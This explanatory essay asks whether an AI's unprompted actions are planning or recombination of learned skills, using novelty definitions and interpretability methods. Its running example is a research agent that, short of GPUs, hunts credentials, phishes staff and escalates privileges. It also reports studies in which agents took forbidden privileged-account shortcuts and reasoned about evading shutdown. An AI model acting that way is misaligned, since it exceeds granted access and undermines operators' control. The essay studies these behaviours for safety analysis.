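# Whether any behavior is new relative to what a model has already learned

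## What is in dispute

AI systems that learn from examples regularly do things that none of the examples contained. A chess program plays on in positions that appear in none of its recorded games, and a coding assistant repairs software that somebody wrote last week. People usually explain a sequence of actions that a system was never shown in one of two ways. Some say that the system planned, meaning that it had a goal, predicted where various actions would lead, and took the ones that led to the goal. Others say that it combined skills and habits it already had from training in an unfamiliar order.

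Whether a behavior is new or a recombination of learned ones matters most for actions that people don't want a system to take. Saying that a system wasn't trained to do something is reassuring only to someone who knows how its training leads to its actions. Another concern is that the recombination account is too easy to defend. Any behavior can be described in familiar terms (a burglary consists of walking, lifting and carrying), so a skeptic can call any behavior recombination without ever being wrong.

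### An AI researcher short of computing power

AI alignment writers Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott argued over a case of this kind in an unfinished written dialogue, *Context-dependent consequentialism*. (They call a system consequentialist if it picks actions for their consequences.) Gillen began by claiming that a highly capable AI must be goal-directed. MacDermott answered that "goal-directed" can mean either having one fixed goal in every context or being able to work toward goals competently while the context determines which goals, if any, the AI pursues. He thought high capability implies only the context-dependent kind. Gillen thought that kind was unstable.

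Their test case is an AI that can carry out a six-month machine learning research project and finds partway through that it needs more computing power. In Gillen's account, the system notices the shortage, looks for sources, and finds a server with GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. It then tries one way after another to get in: scanning its files for login credentials, asking people for access, phishing them, or gaining wider privileges by exploiting a program it is allowed to run. If all of these fail, it goes back and looks for another source. The question is whether the system would do this if its training contained nothing like it. MacDermott prefers to frame this as a question of propensity, since a system could know how to take over a server without using that knowledge when it plans.

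An AI that does research is no longer very hypothetical. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was working with them daily and using more than $600 worth a day.

### The terms

A policy is the rule that determines a system's action from its situation, however the system implements that rule internally. The training distribution is the range of situations that occur in training and how often each kind occurs. By assumption, the route to the extra GPUs is outside this distribution.

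How far a behavior falls outside what a model has already learned depends on its learned representation, the internal features by which the model groups situations and actions as alike or different. A model might treat "no permission" as one kind of situation, whether the locked thing is a file, a database or a server. That grouping is an abstraction, a mapping that treats many detailed situations or actions as one.

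A primitive is a learned unit (a skill, concept or operation) that a given description takes as a basic part. Descriptions can differ in what they take as basic, so "search for credentials" can be one primitive or can be divided into listing files, opening them and matching text. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) uses the word a little more strictly, for a minimal unit of computation or representation that a system can reuse across contexts, such as retrieving the nearest match or comparing two things.

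Recombination is producing a new sequence by joining learned primitives. The closure of a set of primitives *P* under a set of combining rules *C*, which Momennejad and Raileanu write as $\mathcal{L}(P,C)$, is everything that one could in principle build from *P* using *C*. Closures grow quickly. Choosing among twenty tactics at each of ten steps already gives $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion, possible sequences. A system's reach is the tiny part of the closure that it actually produces when a problem requires it. The system therefore needs some way to pick one combination out of the many, and the selection step is whatever process does this.

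Planning is choosing actions by comparing their predicted consequences with a goal. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides this into three testable conditions. The agent must formulate plans, evaluate their consequences, and use them to guide its actions. The last condition excludes a system that makes a good plan but ignores it when acting.

### The case for each side

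MacDermott imagines an AI that learns by imitating human data. It acquires the strategies people use and some general skill at devising strategies, so it occasionally does something no human would have thought of. It is unclear how far this takes the AI from its training data. MacDermott finds it plausible that it only learns to combine humanlike tactics in new ways. In that case, the policy would not generate the option of seizing GPUs, even though no rule forbids it. Gillen had at first guessed, wrongly, that MacDermott meant a planner that searches for any way to reach its goal but has a rule against seizing GPUs.

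Gillen recast this as a position on a spectrum. A program at one end repeats an exact sequence of actions it has memorized. An algorithm at the other end chooses every action on the spot by reasoning backward from the desired outcome. Programs in between memorize increasingly abstract patterns, so they can handle situations that resemble training only abstractly.

MacDermott accepted the spectrum but denied that a whole system has a single place on it. The same AI might choose its chess moves by explicit look-ahead and repeat jokes it has memorized. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence for this from a small model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. The model planned on some programming tasks and improvised on others, with no clear rule about which, and it improvised on a poem where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned.

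Gillen argues for the planning end from the demands of research. Researchers constantly find gaps in their knowledge, fill them, and use what they learned to plan further. An AI that can do research must have learned this pattern across thousands of contexts. If the pattern also works on obstacles that no human has yet overcome, it can't depend very tightly on the contexts in which the AI learned it, so Gillen sees no reason it would fail when the obstacle is a shortage of GPUs. Gillen grants that stored plans and habits save enormous effort in familiar situations, but says they help least with totally new obstacles, because it is then hard to tell which of them still apply. Gillen calls the ability to overcome such obstacles robust planning. The language models of the time mostly seemed to lack it (given an easy version of a well-known riddle, they tended to produce the stock answer), though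 Gillen thought that longer chains of reasoning, as in OpenAI's o1, might provide it.

MacDermott argues that learning systems seem to improve by storing the results of more and more useful computation, so a very capable agent might search no more than a poor one and simply have evaluations and habits that fit together better. For example, two chess programs could run the same tree search, one with excellent learned estimates of who is winning and the other with a few hand-written rules of thumb. The first would play far more purposefully, even though it has no more planning machinery. Gillen answered that if these pieces do add up to robust planning, one should predict that the system will behave like a planner, even one hacked together from pieces.

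Near the end of the dialogue, Gillen argues that over six months of work, an agent might notice that it rarely comes up with certain kinds of ideas and start correcting this. This is probably the hardest point for MacDermott, whose view is reassuring only if the agent doesn't close that gap. A commenter on the dialogue tries to address the problem by restating MacDermott's view. In this version, training might build in patterns like "things a person wouldn't do" so deeply that they override the pursuit of the goal, though this would make the agent somewhat less capable. The commenter also calls this kind of reflection the biggest hurdle.

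Experiments with current agents have tested situations similar to the example but haven't settled the question. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven simulated workplace tasks. In one task, the agent has to submit a GPU job before a deadline and can use either its assigned account or, as a shortcut, a more privileged account that isn't its own. Across all the tasks, agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and 73 of those runs were in three tasks that don't include the GPU one. When the official route was open and the shortcut was forbidden, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. That rose to 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked the official route. Among runs where the shortcut was allowed, making it useless lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points.

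This is roughly what Gillen's planner would do when it met an obstacle. A system might also do it if it had learned from a great deal of human text that people look for a workaround when they are blocked. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that such an act alone doesn't show that the model chose it for its usefulness rather than acting on learned associations. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) give the same caution in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, which studies one model's answers at successive stages of training. The share of answers that contained this kind of reasoning, such as arguments for evading shutdown, rose from 25% to 46% and then fell to 12%. They argue that only examining the inside of the model could link such answers to an internal goal.

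### "Different from training"

The disagreement ultimately depends on how much the GPU route differs from the training data compared with the parts of other novel projects. Gillen claims that any genuinely novel six-month project contains more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than the GPU route does. If so, a system that can handle those parts should also be able to handle the GPU route.

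The dispute depends on what "differ by more" means, and Gillen concedes that "different" isn't well defined. The right measure would have to follow the training algorithm's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to generalize in some ways rather than others. Without such a measure, Gillen relies on intuition. MacDermott had no refutation but hoped for something better than intuition, and wasn't confident which side it would favor.

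Gillen later tried to do without the measure, arguing that with enough varied data the biases hardly matter. MacDermott countered with a known quirk of language models. Some can name Tom Cruise's mother but, given the name Mary Lee Pfeiffer, can't name her son. For such a model, the strategy "look through what I know for anything useful" would work on one problem and fail on its reverse, only because of how training stored the fact. Gillen agreed that retrieval can work in just one direction, but held that the habit of searching is general even if the search sometimes fails.

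Nobody has since supplied the missing measure. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) write that the field still lacks a principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines its behavior in new environments. They try to fill this gap with experiments using over 100 training pipelines and over 250 unfamiliar environments.

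### Why the explanation matters for prediction

Choosing between the two stories matters even if both fit everything a system has done so far. Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows why with two players of tic-tac-toe. One reads the board and the rules and runs the minimax algorithm, which follows each line of play to the end, assumes the opponent always makes the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its moves in a table that covers every position. If the table holds the minimax moves, the two play identically in ordinary games.

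If the rules change so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly, but the table player keeps following its table and loses to any halfway competent opponent. Shah concludes that saying an agent pursues a goal means predicting what it will do in situations it hasn't met. Saying that the table player has the goal of following its table predicts nothing beyond what the table already contains.

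Real cases are less clear. The minimax player adapts to the reversed game only because it takes the rules as an input. If the old rule were built in, it would plan just as carefully and lose. A table with a second column for the reversed game would pass without any planning. So a test that changes the goal is informative only if the tester knows what the system has already stored. Gillen similarly says that to credit a system with robust planning, one has to know enough of its history to rule out repetition, and then see it get past many different new obstacles.

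Most systems of interest probably fall somewhere between Shah's players. In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls goal-directedness "clean" when a system's cognition divides into a goal and a separate engine for pursuing it, so that one could change the goal and keep the engine. It is "messy" when it emerges from many heuristics and impulses triggered by particular situations, with no obvious line between the system's goals and its abilities. Carlsmith expects messy systems to be more brittle, but thinks that even quite advanced AIs will be messy to some extent, because local rules of thumb are fast. A bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons out every trade, though the same instincts would fail in cryptocurrency. Messy systems are not necessarily safe, since humans, as Carlsmith points out, are fairly messy and still seek power.

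### Two questions

One of the two points Gillen and MacDermott dispute is whether a behavior can be new at the level of the abstractions a model has learned. A behavior is new relative to a representation if it doesn't equal any training behavior when both are described in that representation, so the same behavior can be new at one level of description and old at another. The GPU route is new as a list of commands but old as "find out what I lack, find out where it is, get it", and Gillen uses this familiarity as a reason to expect the behavior. Calling a behavior a recombination of known patterns is therefore not reassuring by itself.

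Published papers don't settle what "new" should mean either. In *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, the Obelisk Team (2025) withhold one combination of an environment's elements from training and call the resulting problem truly novel. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) describe combining existing elements as search within a fixed space and say the deeper kind of novelty requires a new primitive that changes the space.

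The other question is whether recombination, which concerns what a sequence is made of, is an alternative to planning, which concerns how the sequence was selected. Shah's minimax player is a clear case of planning, yet it only produces arrangements of legal moves. Carlsmith warns against confusing levels, since even the cleanest goal-directed computation consists of small local steps that aren't themselves goal-directed. A real alternative to planning would be a selection step that works by habit or association, without comparing predicted outcomes with a goal. MacDermott asks, in effect, whether a collection of such habits could be good enough to behave like a competent planner. Gillen thinks this question has almost no content, because under Gillen's definition any algorithm that still brings about an outcome when it meets new obstacles is already consequentialist.

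## Choosing the level at which a behavior is called new

The psychologist Robert Epstein (1986), in *Bringing Cognition and Creativity into the Behavioral Laboratory*, had to choose a level of description because he needed to measure novelty. He proposed studying novelty instead of creativity, which he thought depended too much on a community's taste to be a good laboratory subject.

An observer who looks closely enough will judge every act new, because no animal does exactly the same thing twice. A rat presses a lever sometimes with one paw and sometimes with the other, and the force and duration vary from press to press. The same word spoken twice produces two distinguishable spectrograms. But if the observer ignores too much detail, almost nothing will seem new. Mozart's second symphony, for example, would count as a repeat of what he did when he wrote his first.

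Epstein considered two ways around this. One is to look for new combinations of old behaviors. A painter's hand may already have made every movement it can make, so the next painting is unique in its sequence of strokes. The other is to look at products, such as uncommon words in a composition or block towers above a certain height. Both are workable, but someone still has to decide what counts as one stroke or which features of a tower matter.

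### Skinner's response classes

B. F. Skinner, with whom Epstein later worked, argued in 1935 that the data could determine this choice. He wrote that behavior and environment break along "natural lines of fracture" (reprinted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2024), and his paper was about how to find these lines.

He tried out a definition and checked whether it gave orderly results. An experimenter picks a property, such as "moves the lever down", counts every response that has it, and plots how the rate of responding changes when food follows the response and when the food stops. A smooth curve is evidence that the responses are interchangeable in learning, so a left-paw press strengthens or weakens the habit about as much as a right-paw press does. If the experimenter counted only presses made in one particular way, the curve would become ragged, because the uncounted presses would still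 affect the rate. "Pressing the lever" is therefore a real class whose boundary the experimenter doesn't get to choose.

Other groupings fail this test. All the acts that move an animal's center of gravity north could be grouped together, but nothing about how the animal learns them would connect them. Skinner was just as strict about everyday words like "hiding". He wrote in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 34* that a property can't define a class until someone has demonstrated its "experimental reality". He also admitted that the boundaries of a class are blurred. Lever presses in the light and in the dark weren't perfectly interchangeable, because the lighting made some difference to how pressing died out.

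Epstein didn't think this solved his problem. Skinner needed a unit that recurs, because plotting a curve requires many responses, whereas someone asking about novelty is interested in one special instance. In a later article, *Skinner, Creativity, and the Problem of Spontaneous Behavior* (1991), Epstein also objected to how Skinner's followers explained a novel response. They said that earlier rewards had strengthened the whole class it belonged to, but they gave no way to predict which new responses the class contained, so no observation could prove them wrong. *Response Classes* raises the related question of where a class exists before and after its responses occur, since responses come one at a time and never repeat.

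The complaint about single instances is weaker for AI systems than for pigeons, because a researcher can copy a trained model, put it back in the same situation a thousand times, and train the copies further on different variants of an act. If training one variant away also makes the others rarer, the variants behave like a class in Skinner's sense. Epstein's complaint about prediction still mostly applies, because the researcher has to test an act to find out whether it belongs to the class.

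### A definition

A definition of novelty can at least make the dependence on level explicit. Let $T$ be the set of behaviors in training, and let $\varphi$ be an abstraction, written as a function from behaviors to descriptions. A behavior $b$ is new relative to $\varphi$ if

$$\varphi(b) \neq \varphi(b') \quad \text{for every } b' \in T.$$

Epstein's two observers use opposite extremes of $\varphi$. One keeps every detail, so any behavior that doesn't exactly repeat a training example is new. The other gives every behavior the same description, so nothing is new once training contains a single example.

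An abstraction $\psi$ is coarser than $\varphi$ if it only discards information from $\varphi$, meaning that there is a function $g$ such that $\psi(b) = g(\varphi(b))$ for every $b$. For example, $\varphi$ might list an agent's skills in the order it used them, and $\psi$ might record only how often it used each.

Coarsening can remove novelty but can't create it. Suppose $b$ is not new relative to $\varphi$. Then some training behavior $b'$ has $\varphi(b) = \varphi(b')$. Applying $g$ to both sides gives $\psi(b) = \psi(b')$, so $b$ is not new relative to $\psi$ either.

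Novelty is a stronger finding when the behavior is described coarsely. We learn very little from the fact that an agent issued a string of commands absent from its training, since almost any string of that length would be absent too. It would be much more informative to learn that the agent did something with no counterpart in training even under a description as loose as "gets around a missing permission".

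The result covers only pairs of abstractions where one discards information from the other. Many pairs aren't related this way. For example, a description of which skills an agent used and a description of where it ended up each leave out something the other includes. An agent can use new skills to reach a familiar place, and it can also end up somewhere new using only skills it already had. So the levels can't all be ranked from fine to coarse, and two people can disagree about whether a behavior is new without either having overlooked a detail.

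### Four skills and 256 sequences

Suppose an agent has four skills: push a crate, climb, take a key and open a door. A run has four steps, and the agent may use any skill at any step, so there are $4^4 = 256$ possible runs. Training included 60 of them. In a test, the agent pushes the crate, climbs onto it, takes a key from a shelf and opens the door. This sequence is not among the 60 training runs, but each pair of consecutive steps in it (push-climb, climb-take and take-open) occurs in at least one of them.

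| Level of description | What the observer compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Motor movements | Exact forces, positions and timings | New |
| Whole skill sequences | All four skills in order | New |
| Adjacent pairs | Each two-step stretch, wherever it occurred | Not new |
| Single skills | Each skill, wherever it occurred | Not new |

At the level of motor movements, the verdict hardly depends on the test run at all. A physical robot that repeated one of its 60 training runs would also count as doing something new, because its grip on the crate would differ slightly. (In a simulation without noise, an exact repeat is possible.)

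Kolodny, Edelman and Lotem (2015), in *Evolved to adapt*, define novelty in animal behavior at close to the level of whole sequences. They count a sequence as novel if the individual has never produced it or been exposed to it, and they accept that nearly all such sequences consist of sub-units the animal already knows. They warn that the definition may not be useful for a search algorithm working through a fixed space of possible behaviors, because virtually any solution it found would count as novel.

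The verdict for adjacent pairs is "not new" because the observer treats each two-step stretch as a separate behavior and finds a match for each, possibly in three different training runs. If $\varphi$ instead described the whole run by its set of adjacent pairs, the run would still be new, because push-climb, climb-take and take-open fit together in only one way and therefore identify the sequence. Shortening the stretches works in the same direction as coarsening, because if every pair is familiar, so is every single skill.

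A verdict on whether a behavior is new is informative only if the opposite verdict was possible. The four skills form only 16 possible pairs, and if the trainers had drawn their 60 runs at random, the chance of missing any pair would have been less than one in a thousand. Once training covers all 16, no run of these skills can be new at the level of pairs, so the verdict is known before the test. At the level of whole sequences, 196 of the 256 possible runs would count as new, so the verdict does distinguish some runs from others.

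Trainers can make the pair level informative by deliberately leaving out a combination, as the Obelisk Team did. Of the 256 sequences, 209 avoid the pair climb-open, so trainers could choose all 60 from those. The other 47 would then be new even at the level of pairs.

The skeptic who breaks a burglary down into familiar movements has chosen to describe it at the level of single skills. The description is accurate, but at that level any burglary or house move would count as familiar.

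### Why similarity can't settle the matter

Measuring how alike behaviors are doesn't remove the need to pick a level if every property counts equally. Suppose we count the properties that a test run shares with each training run, give them all equal weight, and call the test run's behavior new if all the counts are low. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that by this measure, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. He named his result the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

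The proof is short for four behaviors $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that an observer can tell apart. A predicate is anything that is true or false of each behavior, such as "begins with a push". Two predicates count as the same if they are true of exactly the same behaviors. Each predicate is therefore a set of four yes-or-no answers, one per behavior, so there are $2^4 = 16$ predicates. The observer can form all of them by listing the behaviors they are true of, as in "is either $a$ or $c$".

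A predicate is true of both $a$ and $b$ if the answers for $a$ and $b$ are yes, and the answers for $c$ and $d$ can each be yes or no. That gives $2 \times 2 = 4$ predicates, which are true of the groups $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,b,c\}$, $\{a,b,d\}$ and $\{a,b,c,d\}$. The same count applies to any pair, so any two of the four behaviors share exactly 4 predicates. Similarly, 4 predicates are true of $a$ but not $b$, 4 are true of $b$ but not $a$, and 4 are true of neither. Any measure of similarity that uses only these counts therefore gives every pair the same score. With $n$ behaviors there are $2^n$ predicates, and any two behaviors share $2^{n-2}$.

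Predicates like "is either $a$ or $c$" may seem illegitimate, and the philosopher Ben Blumson examines several ways of excluding them in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* Allowing only predicates that are true of something removes one of the 16 and leaves the other counts unchanged. Allowing only the most specific predicates, those true of a single behavior, excludes too much, because no two behaviors then share any. Blumson argues that David Armstrong's influential theory, which allows properties formed with "and" but not with "or" or "not", also implies that no two things share any properties. He instead keeps all the properties and weights them by how natural or important they are.

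People usually do the weighting without noticing, by choosing a few features and ignoring the rest. For example, four runs might differ only in whether they start with a push and whether they end with opening the door. On those two features, the run that does both agrees on one with each run that does only one of them, and on neither with the run that does neither. If we replace "ends with opening" with "matched", which is true of a run that does both things or neither, the run that does both now agrees on one feature with the run that does neither. It now least resembles the run that ends with opening but doesn't start with a push. Both vocabularies distinguish the same four runs, and each can define the other's terms, so "matched" sounds contrived only to someone who already thinks in terms of "ends with opening".

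The example works like the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented color word "grue", which applies to green things examined before some date and to blue things otherwise. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treated grue and the ugly duckling as cases of one kind of relativity that comes from logic and language. Quine (1969) argued similarly, without the arithmetic, that if similarity means sharing properties, one still has to decide what counts as a property.

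### Goodman's strictures

Goodman made the broadest attack on similarity in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020). Three of the strictures bear on whether a behavior is new.

Goodman argues that similarity doesn't determine when two acts repeat the same behavior. Someone can throw a tennis ball at a barn door twice with quite different movements. A person who has just swatted a fly and is told "do that again" could reasonably ask whether to kill another fly or repeat the arm motion. In his view, a score determines which performances are of the same symphony, a theory determines which trials repeat the same experiment, and the grouping of ordinary actions varies with people's aims and interests.

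Goodman says he is certain that the future will resemble the past, but not certain how. Any new point on a graph continues some curve through the earlier points, so predicting "more of the same" rules nothing out. Likewise, whatever a model does outside its training distribution will continue its training in some respect, so predicting that it will "act as it did in training" doesn't specify what it will do.

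Goodman's last point is that counting shared properties doesn't measure similarity, and Watanabe's theorem makes the reason exact. Goodman considers weighting properties by importance but finds importance unstable, so which things are alike depends on who is comparing them and when. At an airport check-in desk, a passerby might notice the shape and color of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owners care about where they are going.

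Goodman's remedy is to name the respect in which two things are alike, and he points out that this makes the word "similar" unnecessary. "These runs are similar in that both begin with a push" means only that both begin with a push. The definition with $\varphi$ applies this remedy by replacing "unlike anything in training" with a stated description and a check for matches, but it doesn't specify which description to use.

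### Three sources for the description

An observer can choose $\varphi$ to suit a purpose. In the dispute over the AI researcher that runs short of GPUs, a security team might describe behavior by whether the agent used access that nobody had granted it. The first such act would then be new, even if each command was ordinary. The team can write this description down before the test, without knowing how the model works inside. Any choice of $\varphi$ must depend partly on people's purposes, because only those determine which differences matter.

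A description chosen by purpose may have nothing to do with how the model works. A model might treat a borrowed password and a stolen one as the same thing, or treat two requests differently because of their formatting. Choosing by purpose is also the easiest method to abuse. A developer who wants an embarrassing act to look familiar can describe it more vaguely, and an alarmed critic can add detail until it looks new. Both will always succeed if they go far enough, by the result on coarsening.

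The description can instead come from the model's learned representation. If a model groups all locked things together, practice on one may well serve as practice on the others, however a person would classify them. The representation is therefore a better guide than a person's description to what the model will do next. Researchers who study animals rarely have this option. Kolodny and colleagues decline to use the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's definition of creativity partly because applying it requires access to the learner's internal representation, which is difficult or impossible to get in an animal. Researchers with a neural network's files can read every number in it, although they need other methods to work out what the numbers encode.

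A network has many layers, and each may group situations differently, so there may be no single representation to consult. The layers also encode situations as long lists of numbers, and two situations almost never produce identical lists. Under the strict definition, nearly everything would then be new, and the researcher would be like Epstein's observer who looks too closely. The researcher therefore needs a cutoff for "close enough". By Skinner's idea, a difference inside the network is a good candidate to ignore if it doesn't affect what the model does or learns.

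Gillen's preferred source, the training algorithm's inductive biases, would explain why a model ends up with some groupings and not others. In effect, they are a weighting of predicates. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) sets Watanabe's theorem beside a mathematical ideal of such a weighting, Ray Solomonoff's universal prior:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

Here $x$ is a string of symbols, $U$ is a general-purpose computer, and the sum runs over every program $p$ that makes $U$ output $x$. Since $|p|$ is the program's length in bits, each extra bit halves the program's contribution, and strings with short programs get most of the weight. A similar weighting of predicates would favor "begins with a push" over "is run 17, run 41 or run 58". This breaks the tie in Watanabe's theorem without relying on anyone's interests.

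However, it depends on the programming language. A program that is short in one language can be longer in another, so some of the grue problem returns. No one knows the biases of real neural networks well enough to write them down like this, either. The biases also describe only what training tends to produce. Two training runs on the same data can start from different random settings and end with different groupings, so knowing the algorithm isn't enough to tell which grouping a particular model has.

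A finished model's own representation is the best of these sources for judging it when someone can inspect that representation, because the biases affect what the model does only through what training left inside it. The biases are most useful before training, or when the developer won't let anyone inspect the model. An observer's purpose determines which acts are worth predicting, but it is a poor basis for the predictions.

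### Behavior descriptors in novelty search

Researchers in evolutionary computation have had to write the choice of level into their programs. In 2008, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search, which breeds a population of candidate solutions, such as controllers for a walking robot, and rewards each one for behaving differently from earlier ones, not for getting closer to a goal. An ordinary search might reward the robot that falls farthest forward, which probably doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search rewards falling in a new way, and after it has found a few ways to fall, it rewards a robot that doesn't fall right away, because that behavior is new.

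A computer can't reward difference without a measure of it. The programmer therefore supplies a behavior descriptor, which turns whatever a candidate did into a list of numbers, and a distance between such lists. A candidate's novelty is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbors among the behaviors found so far. In the notation of *NOVELEAT*, a paper on combining novelty search with an ordinary objective, this is

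$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbor of $x$. The descriptor plays the role of $\varphi$. With $k = 1$ and the training runs as the comparison set, $\rho$ is above zero exactly when the behavior is new under the earlier definition. Unlike that definition, $\rho$ also gives a degree of novelty, which suits networks whose internal lists of numbers never match exactly.

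The four-skill agent shows how much a run's novelty depends on the descriptor. Suppose that training included climb-push-take-open. If the descriptor counts how often the agent used each skill, that run and the test run have the same descriptor, because each uses every skill once. The distance between them is zero, so for $k = 1$ the test run's novelty is also zero. If the descriptor instead lists the skill at each step, and the distance is the number of steps that differ, the test run is two steps away from climb-push-take-open. It is at least one step away from every other training run, so its novelty is at least 1. A search that rewards novelty would therefore reward the test run only under the second descriptor.

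Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen call the descriptor a critical choice in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*. People usually design it by hand, which limits it to the features they think of, so the paper presents a method for learning it automatically.

A person judging an AI system's behavior could follow the older practice of fixing the descriptor by hand before the search begins. They would write down the descriptor and the cutoff before looking at the run, and estimate what share of possible runs would count as new. For push-climb-take-open, the share is 196 out of 256 at the level of whole sequences and zero at the level of single skills.

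## Finding out which abstractions a model has learned

To judge whether a behavior is new to a model, we need to know how the model represents it. Suppose a security team wants to know whether an agent groups locked files, databases and servers as "no permission". The evidence is in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for a given input. To work out what these encode, researchers mostly use probes, sparse autoencoders, and interventions that swap activations between inputs.

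### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from the activations. The team would run the agent on several hundred situations, label each one "permission" or "no permission", and record the activations $h$ at one layer. They would then fit weights $W$ and an offset $b$ so that the prediction

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

matches the labels, where $g$ turns a score into a probability. This is the linear probe, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it. If the team fits the probe on files alone and it also works on servers, the activations for the two have something in common.

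High accuracy from a linear probe shows that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Low accuracy is harder to interpret because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, information can be present without being linearly decodable. A more flexible probe might find it, but it might also learn the grouping from the labels even if the model hasn't.

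Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the patches showing the objects, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from another image didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. A grouping that the model stores but never uses is a poor choice of $\varphi$ because it doesn't help predict what the model will do.

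### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a property that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores far more features than its activations have dimensions. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and only a few are active at once. The autoencoder is a second network that approximates an activation vector $x$ as

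$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where the $d_j$ are learned directions and most of the coefficients $z_j$ are zero. Its training minimizes the error of this reconstruction, with a penalty or a hard limit on how many features are active. A person or another model then looks at the inputs that activate each feature and gives it a name. A feature that is active for locked files, databases and servers, and for little else, would be a candidate for "no permission".

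A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are the model's own. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most frequent features. This is a serious weakness for judging whether a behavior is new, because the abstractions behind an unusual behavior may well be rare. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts frozen at or near random values scored almost as well on the interpretability of their features as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90).

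Results can also depend on the random seed. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that about 70% of features differed between autoencoders trained on the same model and data. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found more overlap in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), where they trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small older model. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. The features that almost never reappeared mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. If a judgment that a behavior is new depends on one of these features, retraining the autoencoder could change that judgment, so it is safer to rely on features that recur.

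### Swapping internal states

To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that split a true/false probe into autoencoder features and deleted some of them from the model. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behavior flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

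An interchange intervention tests the more specific claim that a particular abstraction governs the behavior. For example, a researcher might hypothesize that a language model adds two-digit numbers by computing whether to carry a one. The researcher runs the model on 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and on 18 + 11, which doesn't. They then copy the part of the activations that supposedly holds the carry from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer 81 instead of 91. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

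The carry may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher first needs an alignment map, a reversible change of coordinates that gathers the carry into a few coordinates. The most common method, distributed alignment search, uses a rotation of the activation space as the map and trains it so that the swaps give the predicted answers as often as possible.

The security team could use the same method by copying the supposed "no permission" state from a run with a locked database into a run with an open file. If the agent then starts looking for credentials to the file, this is much better evidence for a shared abstraction than an accurate probe would be, though other abstractions might also fit the result.

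### When several abstractions fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether explanations were unique in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. In it they found 85 circuits, parts of the network that gave the right answers on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways. They also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, and both fit perfectly. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, although training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

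Two abstractions can fit a model equally well but lead to opposite conclusions about whether a behavior is new. For example, XOR can be computed from whether at least one input is on and whether both are, or from whether only A is on and whether only B is. Suppose both descriptions fit a network trained on every input except "both on". That input is new under the first description, because "both are on" was never true in training, but not under the second, where it gives the same values as "both off".

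| Input | At least one on? Both on? | Only A on? Only B on? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (in training) | no, no | no, no |
| Only A (in training) | yes, no | yes, no |
| Only B (in training) | yes, no | no, yes |
| Both (test) | yes, yes | no, no |
| Verdict on the test input | New | Not new |

Under the second description, "both on" is the same as "neither on", so it isn't new to the network. Neither description is coarser than the other, so we can't use the result on coarsening to choose between the two verdicts.

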